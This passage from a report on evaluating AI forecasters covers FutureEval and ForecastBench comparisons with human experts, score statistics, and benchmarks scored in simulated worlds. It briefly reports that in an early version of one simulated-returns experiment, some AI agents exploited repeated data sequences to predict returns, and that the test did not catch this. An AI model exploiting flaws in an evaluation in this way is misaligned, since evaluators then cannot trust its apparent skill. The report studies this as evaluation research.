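The evidence on larger gains is mixed. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove logical inconsistencies and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. FutureSearch's repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by up to 0.003, and four of the improvements were significant. FutureSearch's reviewer can draw on its own knowledge, so some of the gain may come from a second opinion rather than from consistency.

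For distant events, consistency may be the only evidence available. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and FutureSearch considers consistency the best current signal for forecasts decades ahead. But both found the link between consistency and accuracy on questions that resolved within months, and nobody has yet shown that it holds over decades. An evaluator can use failed checks to find forecasts that need fixing, but should not treat a passed check as evidence that a long-range forecast is accurate.

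## Reading the live comparisons of AI systems and human forecasters

Two public projects compare AI systems with expert human forecasters. Metaculus's FutureEval gives both sides the same questions, about 100 per season. ForecastBench has scored AI systems on thousands of questions, but its superforecasters answered only one set, in July 2024. By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems and the human experts had nearly equal scores in both projects. Luck affects these scores enough that either side could still be moderately better.

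### How FutureEval works

In spring 2026, 173 AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters (Pros), whom Metaculus selects for their track records, answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten bots into one team forecast and the Pros' forecasts into another, using the median on yes/no questions.

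Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck in qualifying did not inflate their result against the Pros.

The head-to-head score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where each probability is the one the team gave to what actually happened. This is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores, with positive numbers favouring the bots. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%, the bots get −15 if the event happens and +29 if it does not.

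The two teams worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, but they answered in the last hour and a half, so they could find news that appeared after a Pro had finished. When the answer to a numeric question had to be a whole number, some developers also raised their bots' scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers. Humans, who enter numeric forecasts by clicking on a screen, cannot easily do this. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

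### What the scores show

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. With about 100 questions, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2, which gives the interval in the table.

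Over the first four seasons the bots seemed to fall further behind, but luck could explain the trend. As Metaculus notes, the true score might have been −15 throughout, and all four intervals include that value.

The later improvement is unlikely to be luck. The average score rose from −14.5 over the first four seasons to −0.8 over the last two, a difference of 13.7 with a standard error of only about 3.1. Better bots are the most likely reason, but the score measures the gap between bots and Pros, so changes in the Pros or the questions could also have moved it. The further change from spring to summer 2026 is much too small to interpret (p = 0.784).

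### Why a small gap does not prove equality

Both 2026 results rule out a deficit of 8.9 points, the smallest of the earlier estimates, but not smaller differences that could still matter. Suppose the Pros gave exactly the right probability on events with a 50% chance, and the bots were always off by 10 percentage points. The bots' expected score would be −2.0, well inside both intervals. An error of 15 percentage points would give −4.7, which is still inside both. The bots could also be the better team, since both intervals extend above 2.

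The p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The spring p-value of 0.247 comes from a one-sided test, so the value to compare with 0.935 is the two-sided one, about 0.49.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because its interval is wider. To pass an equivalence test at the 5% level with a limit of five points, the 90% interval has to lie within five points of zero. The spring interval of −4.3 to 1.8 passes, while the summer interval of about −5.5 to 5.0 narrowly fails.

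If the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining their estimates with more weight on the less noisy one gives about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This interval may be too narrow, because it treats the questions as independent although many concern the same few months of news. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap, Metaculus would need about 650 independent questions if scores varied as much as in spring, and about 2,000 if they varied as much as in summer.

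The title of Wilson's (2026) paper on the spring results, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the estimated gap well. The true gap could be several times larger, or the bots could be ahead.

### Other ways to count the results

In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would have happened less than 1% of the time. But a team can win most questions and still be less accurate, like the overconfident forecaster in the earlier example. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins, so the average scores were close.

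The average also combines different types of question. The bots scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numeric ones, so the overall result may not apply to someone who only needs yes/no forecasts. But with 63 yes/no questions and only nine multiple-choice ones, these differences could be luck, and Metaculus advises against giving them much weight.

When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually, the Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The teams could still be nearly equal, because combining forecasts cancels some individual errors and may help bots more than Pros. In spring, the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

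Adding weaker bots eventually made the team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The best spring result came from a team of four bots. Reporting that as the main result would bring back the selection problem, because the team's size would have been chosen using the scores.

Rankings also depend on which competitors are counted. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, a separate contest open to the public, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people, or in the top 3%. But according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

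### The parity claim on ForecastBench

Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms (market questions) and half from data series such as stock prices (dataset questions). The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As in FutureEval, the results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a range of differences in skill.

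The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It added that the results could change as more questions resolved, and that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the evidence was more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

Some later accounts made stronger claims. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the institute's July post among the evidence. That post does not establish that any system beats the superforecasters.

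The institute also reported that 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April. Some decline is normal, since early leaders have often been lucky. The institute says its own analysis suggests the preliminary rankings are fairly stable.

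### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI systems can match them. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It said that Good Judgment's forecasters work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and cited experimental evidence that teams do better than individuals.

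This is a good reason not to treat the human score on ForecastBench as the best that superforecasters can do. But the age of the forecasts does not by itself favour the humans or the AI systems. On market questions, the comparison underrates recent AI systems if market prices have become harder to beat since 2024, and overrates them if prices have become easier to beat.

FutureEval avoids some of these problems because its Pros answer new questions each season and can discuss them. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had led every competition "by a large margin", which described the results available in July. In September, Metaculus published the spring result, which was much closer.

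Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while market odds were in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One event is not enough to show that 100% was the better forecast. The whole test is also small, because the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

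### Comparing forecasters with the market price

In August 2026, Dominus tested whether 527 ForecastBench entries had beaten the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The correction used, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of the results it flags.

The test compared forecasts with the price from the day they were due, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the older price in the forecasters' prompts. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the price in the prompt would therefore trail by about 0.008 on average, which could be enough to count as significantly worse over thousands of questions. This made the test somewhat too strict as a measure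 of whether forecasters improved on what they were given.

Copying the older price would have scored 70.9%, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

Only two entries had 95% intervals that lay entirely on the better side of the market price before the correction.

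| Entry | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Dominus calculates that 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and that if all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about 2.2 would pass the uncorrected test by chance.

Dominus argues that these two results still deserve attention because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. The institute had singled out Cassi's system because it was already scoring well, partly on the same questions, so luck may have helped it get singled out.

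In the same figures, Cassi's system leads the superforecasters on market questions by only about 0.005 in Brier score. The institute called this the first such lead by any AI system. The system and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent. The lead has a margin of error of about 0.024, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either.

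Good Judgment asks whether the leading systems are forecasting independently or just combining market prices. Copying one price does not easily explain Cassi's score of 76.6%, since even the newer price would have scored only 72.3%. But a system might beat any single price by combining prices from several markets. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that it seemed "about right", so their score does not measure independent forecasting either.

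### The 57 human questions

The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and 57 had resolved by August 2026. Their Brier score on those was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. A few different outcomes could have erased this lead. Suppose the superforecasters gave an event 90% and the market gave it 80%. The superforecasters' score is 0.03 better than the market's if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it doesn't. Changing one such outcome from yes to no shifts the average difference over 57 questions by 0.0035, so five such changes would have been enough.

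ForecastBench weights market and dataset questions equally in its overall score, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions. All the forecasts were also made in the same month, so one later event may have affected several questions.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to the market price as leading language models did. This result comes from the same July 2024 round, so any luck in those outcomes affects both findings, and they are not independent evidence of human skill.

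### Why the human score fell

The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The reason is how ForecastBench converts a score relative to the market into a percentage:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + a))

Here a is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, including those the forecaster never answered.

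| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score, C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters relative to the market, a | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's Brier Index | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3% | 75.6% |

As more questions resolved, the market's average score got worse, which increased C and lowered everyone's index. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with the 76.6% that Cassi's system had in August would put the humans 3.7 points ahead, but on the August scale they were one point behind.

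The change in C also affects comparisons made on a single date. In April, Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' 80.3% and the best AI system's 75.8% into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their questions, while the 0.039 is C + a. With August's value of C and the same performance relative to the market, the figures would be 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error rate would seem only a third larger. It is safer to report the difference between the scores, which stays at 0.02.

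The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. If AI systems answered the same questions, the new human forecasts would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, but they would not necessarily show who is better. If the difference between humans and AI varied from question to question as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market did, detecting a gap of 0.005 with 80% power would take about 1,500 resolved questions, and each ForecastBench round has only 250 market questions.

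## Scoring forecasts in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, an evaluator can replay a saved situation many times, estimate an event's probability from how often it occurs, and score forecasts against that estimate.

### The procedure

1. Run the simulated world to a chosen point and save its complete state.
2. Write a report that contains only what the forecasters may know, and fix the questions.
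3. Collect all the forecasts. The forecasters should not have access to the simulator, since they could run replays themselves.
4. Load the saved state N times, each time with new random numbers, and continue until the questions resolve.
5. For each question, find the share of replays in which the event happened, p̂, and score the forecast q as (q − p̂)².

For questions about a number, the evaluator can compute the CRPS against each replay and average the results.

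Each replay is an independent draw with probability P, the event's probability given the saved state. The share p̂ therefore averages P and has variance P(1 − P)/N, which gives

E[(q − p̂)²] = (q − P)² + P(1 − P)/N

The last term is the outcome luck that remains after N replays. For an event with a 30% chance, it shrinks as follows.

| Replays | Leftover noise in the expected score | Standard error of p̂ |
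|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 46 points |
| 5 | 0.042 | 20 points |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 5 points |

Even with 20 replays, the leftover noise is about as large as the penalty for a forecast that is off by ten percentage points. The evaluator can estimate it from the replays and subtract it. Since p̂² averages P² + P(1 − P)/N, the product p̂(1 − p̂) averages P(1 − P)(N − 1)/N. Dividing by N − 1 gives an estimate that is right on average:

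corrected score = (q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1)

Suppose a forecaster says 0.3 and the event happens in 8 of 20 replays. The uncorrected score is 0.01, the correction is 0.24/19 = 0.0126, and the corrected score is −0.0026. Negative scores like this balance the cases in which luck makes the forecast look worse than it is. The correction needs at least two replays. It subtracts the same amount from every forecaster who answered the same questions, so it doesn't change their ranking. The correction matters when the evaluator wants to know how large the errors are, or compares worlds with different numbers of replays.

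A corrected score still includes the effect of anything the report leaves out, so even the best possible forecast in the earlier border example averages 0.12.

The log score is harder to correct. To measure forecasting error, the evaluator subtracts the score p̂ would get on the replays, but p̂ fits those replays better than the true probability does. The estimated error is therefore too high by about 1/(2N) on average. With 20 replays that is 0.025, almost as much as the true penalty of 0.028 for forecasting 20% when the probability is 30%. This doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters, because the same amount again cancels.

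### More worlds or more replays

Replays remove the luck in what happens after the save, but the test still includes only a sample of the possible worlds. In the border example, where a quarter of neighbours are hostile, a forecast of 0.3 beats one of 0.1 by 0.28 in hostile worlds and loses by 0.04 in friendly ones. If the sample contains too few hostile worlds, the worse forecaster may score better, however many times the evaluator replays each world.

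Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, study the same tradeoff in coding tests, where a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Their formula carries over to W worlds with N replays each:

variance of the average score difference = (B + V/N) / W

Here B is the variance of the expected difference from world to world, and V is the average variance that outcome luck adds within a world. Unlimited replays can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + V/B. The best number of replays per world is

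N* = √(V × cost of a world / (B × cost of a replay))

The cost of a world includes generating it and paying for the forecasts. In the border example, B is 0.0192 and V is 0.0144. The table shows how many worlds it takes to detect the better forecaster's lead with 80% power, and the total cost if a new world costs as much as ten replays.

| Replays per world | Worlds needed | Total cost, in replays |
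|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 1,810 |
| 3 | 118 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 101 | 2,030 |
| 20 | 98 | 2,930 |
| Unlimited | 94 | – |

Three replays per world is the most efficient choice here. Even if creating a world took as many resources as 100 replays, the best number would be only about nine.

The evaluator can estimate B and V from a pilot with two or three replays per world. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. For the typical model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because on most problems a model either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five. They also show that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on those 99 problems alone, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be,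 because the choice of problems adds no random variation.

That second case also arises in forecasting. A developer who compares two versions of a system on a fixed set of worlds, and doesn't want to generalize beyond them, can ignore B, so only the total number of replays matters. Replays are also the only way to find out how wrong a forecast was in a particular world.

### Many questions from few worlds

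Lee and colleagues released ForecastBench-Sim in June 2026. They stop each Freeciv game at turn 60 and ask about seven later turns, from turn 90 to turn 270. The benchmark has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, all from 11 worlds. It scores forecasts against a single continuation of each game. Scoring them against the frequency of outcomes over replays is a proposed extension.

Each world supplies about 423 yes/no questions, and one war can affect the answers to many of them. If the score differences between two models have a correlation of 0.05 within a world, the 4,655 questions carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. Replaying the same 11 worlds would reduce the effect of luck in how each game unfolded, but a different 11 could still change the rankings.

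Nine models answered every part of the benchmark. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would have done better by answering 50% every time. Their average score rose from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell to 0.264 at 210. The models could read the reports, since none had a Brier score above 0.032 when Lee and colleagues asked about facts stated in them. People also found the task hard. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 numerical questions, the group's average forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

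The numerical questions gave a different ranking of models. OpenAI's o3 had the best rescaled CRPS (0.283) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst (0.590). In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) examined such differences on the same benchmark, ranking 28 models by an index of general ability. On numerical questions 30 turns ahead, more capable models tended to have better CRPS, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At 210 turns, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes/no questions about the same worlds, more capable models did better.

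Most of the problem came from the models' 90th percentiles, the values that they forecast the answer had only a 10% chance of exceeding. More capable models detected that a quantity was growing fast and raised their 90th percentiles, which were then far too high when a war or collapse ended the growth. The Brier penalty for such a mistake on a yes/no question is at most 1, but CRPS has no upper limit.

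A game world has too many interacting features to show which one caused the problem, so Merrill and colleagues built simpler worlds. They simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend, and showed the models only the rising part. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. Simulation also allowed a matched control, which real data rarely provide, in which the series had the same kind of sudden drop but grew linearly beforehand. On these series, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. This suggests that the problem comes from the combination of accelerating growth and a reversal, since a sudden drop alone did not produce it.

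### Estimating the best attainable score

In October 2026, Li and colleagues released CivWorldBench, which has 475 Freeciv worlds with four decision points each. With that many worlds, the evaluator can resample whole worlds to get reliable error bars. The evaluator still scores each forecast against one continuation, and uses the replays to estimate how good a score could be.

At 92 of the 1,900 decision points, Li and colleagues ran eight new replays and added an earlier rerun, making nine. The frequency of an event in any eight of these replays can serve as a forecast for the ninth, but it is a noisy estimate of the event's probability. If the event has a 30% chance, the expected Brier score of this forecast is 0.21 + 0.21/8 = 0.236, compared with 0.21 for a forecaster who knew the probability. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/7 from the score, where p̂ is the frequency in the eight replays, removes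 the excess on average.

Meteorologists use the same correction for forecasts made from a set of simulated weather paths. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports these "fair" scores, which estimate the score an infinitely large set would get, so that sets of different sizes can be compared. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the fair CRPS requires the set's members to be independent draws from the same distribution. Replays therefore need to start from identical conditions and use unrelated random numbers.

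Identical conditions were hard to arrange. Loading a saved Freeciv game makes the computer-controlled civilizations reconsider their form of government, so government changes occur at different rates in replays and uninterrupted games. Recording the world every ten turns also missed civilizations that ran out of money only briefly. On questions about running out of money, the estimated best attainable score was −0.43, worse than stating the base rate, but it rose to 0.29 when the researchers recorded every turn. An evaluator should therefore start every continuation, including the one that supplies the official outcomes, by loading the same file, and should record them all equally often.

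The table compares some of the models with the resulting ceilings. For quantities, a score of 0 means doing as well as a simple trend, and 1 would be perfect. For events, the score is the improvement in Brier score over a baseline. That baseline is the base rate printed in the question or, for questions about the future leader, a forecast that names the current one.

| Forecaster | Quantities | Events |
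|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.023 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | −0.031 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.021 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.108 |

To save money, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were asked questions at only 190 decision points, so their scores are less certain than the other models' scores.

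The ceiling assumes knowledge of the complete saved state. Li and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes from the models and not from noisy targets, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol got much closer to the ceiling across all tasks when it had a manual and tools. The evidence from forecasting alone is weaker, since with that help GPT-5.6 Sol only matched GLM-5.3 on quantities and did no better on events than it had without help. Nobody has shown that the reports contain enough information to get close to 0.108. The problem is greater when a model sees only what a single civilization can see, because the ceiling on quantities stays at 0.68 while much of the map is hidden. The best model scored 0.22 in that setting.

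An evaluator could estimate how well outcomes can be forecast from the reports by training a statistical model on reports and outcomes from thousands of other simulated worlds. The model's score on the test worlds would show that forecasts based on the reports can do at least that well.

### Hidden traits and rules

Questions about hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilization is, involve no outcome luck because the saved file contains the correct answer. But a hidden fact makes a fair question only if it affects something the forecaster can observe. In the standard version of Freeciv, several personality traits had little or no effect on behaviour, so Li and colleagues had to change the program to make those traits matter. They also ask about the speed of research only if the report covers at least two completed technologies, and they remove summaries of each civilization's current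 plans, which could reveal its personality.

The models rank civilizations on four traits and sort three world rules (disaster frequency, city growth and research speed) into three levels each.

| Forecaster | Pairs of civilizations in the right order | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or always choosing the most common level | 50% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 48% |
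| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 56% | 70% |
| Statistical reference with extra data | 59% | 93% |

The two columns show different kinds of difficulty. Personality leaves little trace, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is about 60% of the way from guessing to the statistical reference. The published figure is 34% because Li and colleagues scored the models on all pairs but set the ceiling at 66%, the reference's accuracy on pairs with very different personalities.

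The rules leave much clearer evidence. Growth and research follow formulas, and anyone who knows them can work backwards from what they observe. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the manual, which contains these formulas, raised its accuracy by 20 points. The unassisted models therefore lacked knowledge of the game more than evidence about the world.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use forecasts to decide whether to act. In the real world, an evaluator sees what happened after the action taken, but not what would have happened otherwise. With a simulator, the evaluator can copy a saved game, edit one copy, and continue both. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization to a republic in some games and gave it 500 gold in others. All nine models forecast the edited worlds better, on average, when given a description of the edit.

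Li and colleagues test whether models can predict the size of the effect. They use 11 kinds of edit, which include destroying cities, changing a civilization's personality and making disasters more frequent. The predicted effect is the difference between a model's median forecasts with and without the edit, and the realized effect is the difference between the two continuations. The score, called Capture, is

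Capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − realized effect|) / (sum of |realized effect|)

Suppose an edit lowers a civilization's population by 10 in one world and 6 in another, a total fall of 16. A forecaster who predicts a fall of 8 in both worlds has a total error of 4 and scores 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. A forecaster who predicts a fall of 20 in both has a total error of 24 and scores −0.5. Predicting no effect always scores 0.

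A forecast that predicted the mechanism perfectly would still not score 1, because the two continuations also differ by chance. Starting both with the same random numbers doesn't prevent this. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a simulated vaccine that does nothing. The program draws one extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later event then gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine, so people fall ill and recover at different times. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) finds that matched runs quickly stop resembling each other after the first difference.

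To measure this noise, Li and colleagues pair each real edit with a placebo, an edit that should have almost no effect, such as raising a trait by 3 points instead of 90. If placebo edits move a quantity by a typical (root-mean-square) amount σ, and the noise is normally distributed, even a perfect prediction misses by about 0.8σ on average. The highest attainable Capture is then

1 − 0.8 × (sum of σ) / (sum of |realized effect|)

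This averages 0.39 across the kinds of edit, so chance accounts for errors about 61% as large as the realized effects. A placebo didn't change the quantity in 56% of cases.

Without the manual and tools, Claude Opus 5 had the best Capture score, −0.08, and nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to 0.13. Noise cannot explain the negative scores, because a forecaster who predicts no effect faces the same noise and scores 0. The models overreacted, and most changed their forecasts roughly as much for a placebo as for a real edit. Their scores were negative even though Capture leaves out cases in which the quantity did not change, which favours forecasters who predict large effects.

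The models were better at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall. Claude Opus 5 was right 65% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual was right 76% of the time, more than the roughly 71% that the noise estimate implies for a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the mechanism. This is possible because the measure skips cases in which the forecaster predicts no change, so a cautious forecaster can avoid the hardest ones.

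An evaluator could reduce the noise by running many replays of both versions. Suppose an edit raises the chance of war from 30% to 40%. The difference in outcome between one replay of each version has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, so estimating the ten-point effect with a standard error of five points would take 180 replays of each.

Buffalo and colleagues propose a remedy that needs fewer replays. The program computes each random number from the starting seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3", so the event gets the same number in both versions. If one such number decided whether war broke out, the edit would change the outcome in 10% of paired replays and leave it unchanged in the rest. The variance would fall to 0.09, and 36 pairs would be enough. A war in a long game depends on thousands of events, so the reduction would be smaller, but the method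 also removes differences unrelated to the edit.

### A robot with known probabilities

Some simulated worlds are small enough that the evaluator can run every possibility. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, simulate a robot arm that pushes a cube past a fragile object. The result depends on friction, control delay and a small error in the measured gap, none of which the forecaster sees. There are 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 equally likely combinations, so running all 80 gives exact probabilities. These probabilities are conditional on what the forecaster knows, so a perfect score is possible.

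The forecaster is a small language model that reads a description of the scene and assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes. Nine of these are hazards, in which the cube falls or hits the object. After the model was trained on exact probabilities, its hazard forecasts were off by 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

Shi and colleagues then continued the training with Bradley–Terry, a common method for learning from comparisons. A judge picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to what happened, and training raises the model's probability for that outcome relative to the other. The judge was always truthful, yet training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs.

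A simpler case shows why. Suppose a cube stops short of a target half the time, goes past it half the time, and never stops on it. In each comparison, the outcome closer to what happened wins. "On target" beats "past" when the cube stops short and beats "short" when it goes past, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. "Short" and "past" also each win half of their comparisons with each other. The training method therefore gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one-third, even though the cube never stops on the target.

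Adding comparisons did not reduce the misplaced probability, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per scene and between 38 and 43 with 64 or more. The researchers had calculated before training that it would settle near 38. When they trained the same starting model on the same comparisons with a method that took the judge's rule into account, the model put less than 1.5 points on outcomes that never occurred.

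An evaluator who checked only the model's favourite outcome would have seen almost no change, because that outcome matched the truly most likely one about 94% of the time, compared with 95% before. Scores on single outcomes would have shown, over enough scenes, that the forecasts had become worse, but not which outcomes had gained or lost probability, because you can't tell from one run whether an outcome never happens or just didn't happen that time. In one scene, the forecast probability of a hazard rose to 37% when the true probability was 20%. Under a rule that cancelled any push with a forecast hazard probability above 23%, the robot wrongly cancelled about 13% of pushes, up from 2%.

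"Never" here means never in the 80 combinations. Some of the missing outcomes occurred in a finer grid of 252 combinations, and after retraining, the misplaced probability was 34 to 37 points. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible. After the researchers removed them and retrained the model, the misplaced probability was 27 to 30 points.

### Being right about the process

Researchers who know how a simulated world works can also separate claims about the process that generates outcomes from claims about one stretch of outcomes, which are often hard to tell apart in real data. For example, an analyst might claim that a variable predicts stock returns, which is about the process, or that a forecast based on it will beat the historical average over the next 30 years, which is about one stretch of outcomes.

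Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight candidate predictors. One candidate had a weak effect in some samples, but none did in 110 of them. The agents built forecasting models, reported whether they expected to beat the historical average, and gave a probability of doing so over the next 360 months, which they could not see.

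The table shows how often each agent claimed it would win, first with no real predictor and then with one that explained 1% of the variance in returns. The last two columns cover all the cases in which the agent made that claim.

| | Claims, no predictor | Claims, real predictor | Average stated chance of winning | Actually won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 69% | 48% |
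| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 54% | 8% |
| Conventional statistical test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra found more real predictors than the conventional test but also raised far more false alarms. When Liu loosened the test to allow as many false alarms as each agent raised, no agent was clearly better than the test, and Qwen3-32B was worse.

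Results over the later 360 months would be a poor guide to whether a predictor was real. Even a forecaster who knew the exact effect of a predictor that explains 1% of the variance would lose to the historical average in about one in six such 360-month periods. With a predictor that explains 0.25%, they would lose in about one in three. A model built on a useless variable can also win by luck. The agents' claims about predictability should therefore be scored against the known process that generated the data, and their stated chances of beating the historical average against the realized results. The agents were overconfident about those chances by 18 to 46 percentage points.

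Liu then told the three commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%. Detection of real predictors also fell, from 74% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 59% to 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol (the 59% comes from a fresh set of runs). An evaluator who had only the cases with no predictor would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in detection.

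The simulator can also contain regularities that its designer did not intend. In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu created the random shocks by reusing stretches of real financial data. The same sequences recurred in later months, and some of the agents' models matched recent returns to an earlier sequence and used it to predict the next return. Because the repeats continued into the test period, testing on held-back data did not reveal the problem. Liu based the main error rates on samples with freshly generated shocks.

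## Checking whether skill in simulated worlds carries over

A simulator can show very precisely how well a model forecasts the simulated world, but not whether the model would forecast elections or inflation well. Researchers have tested this by checking whether the models that forecast well in simulation also forecast real-world events well.

### Do the rankings agree?

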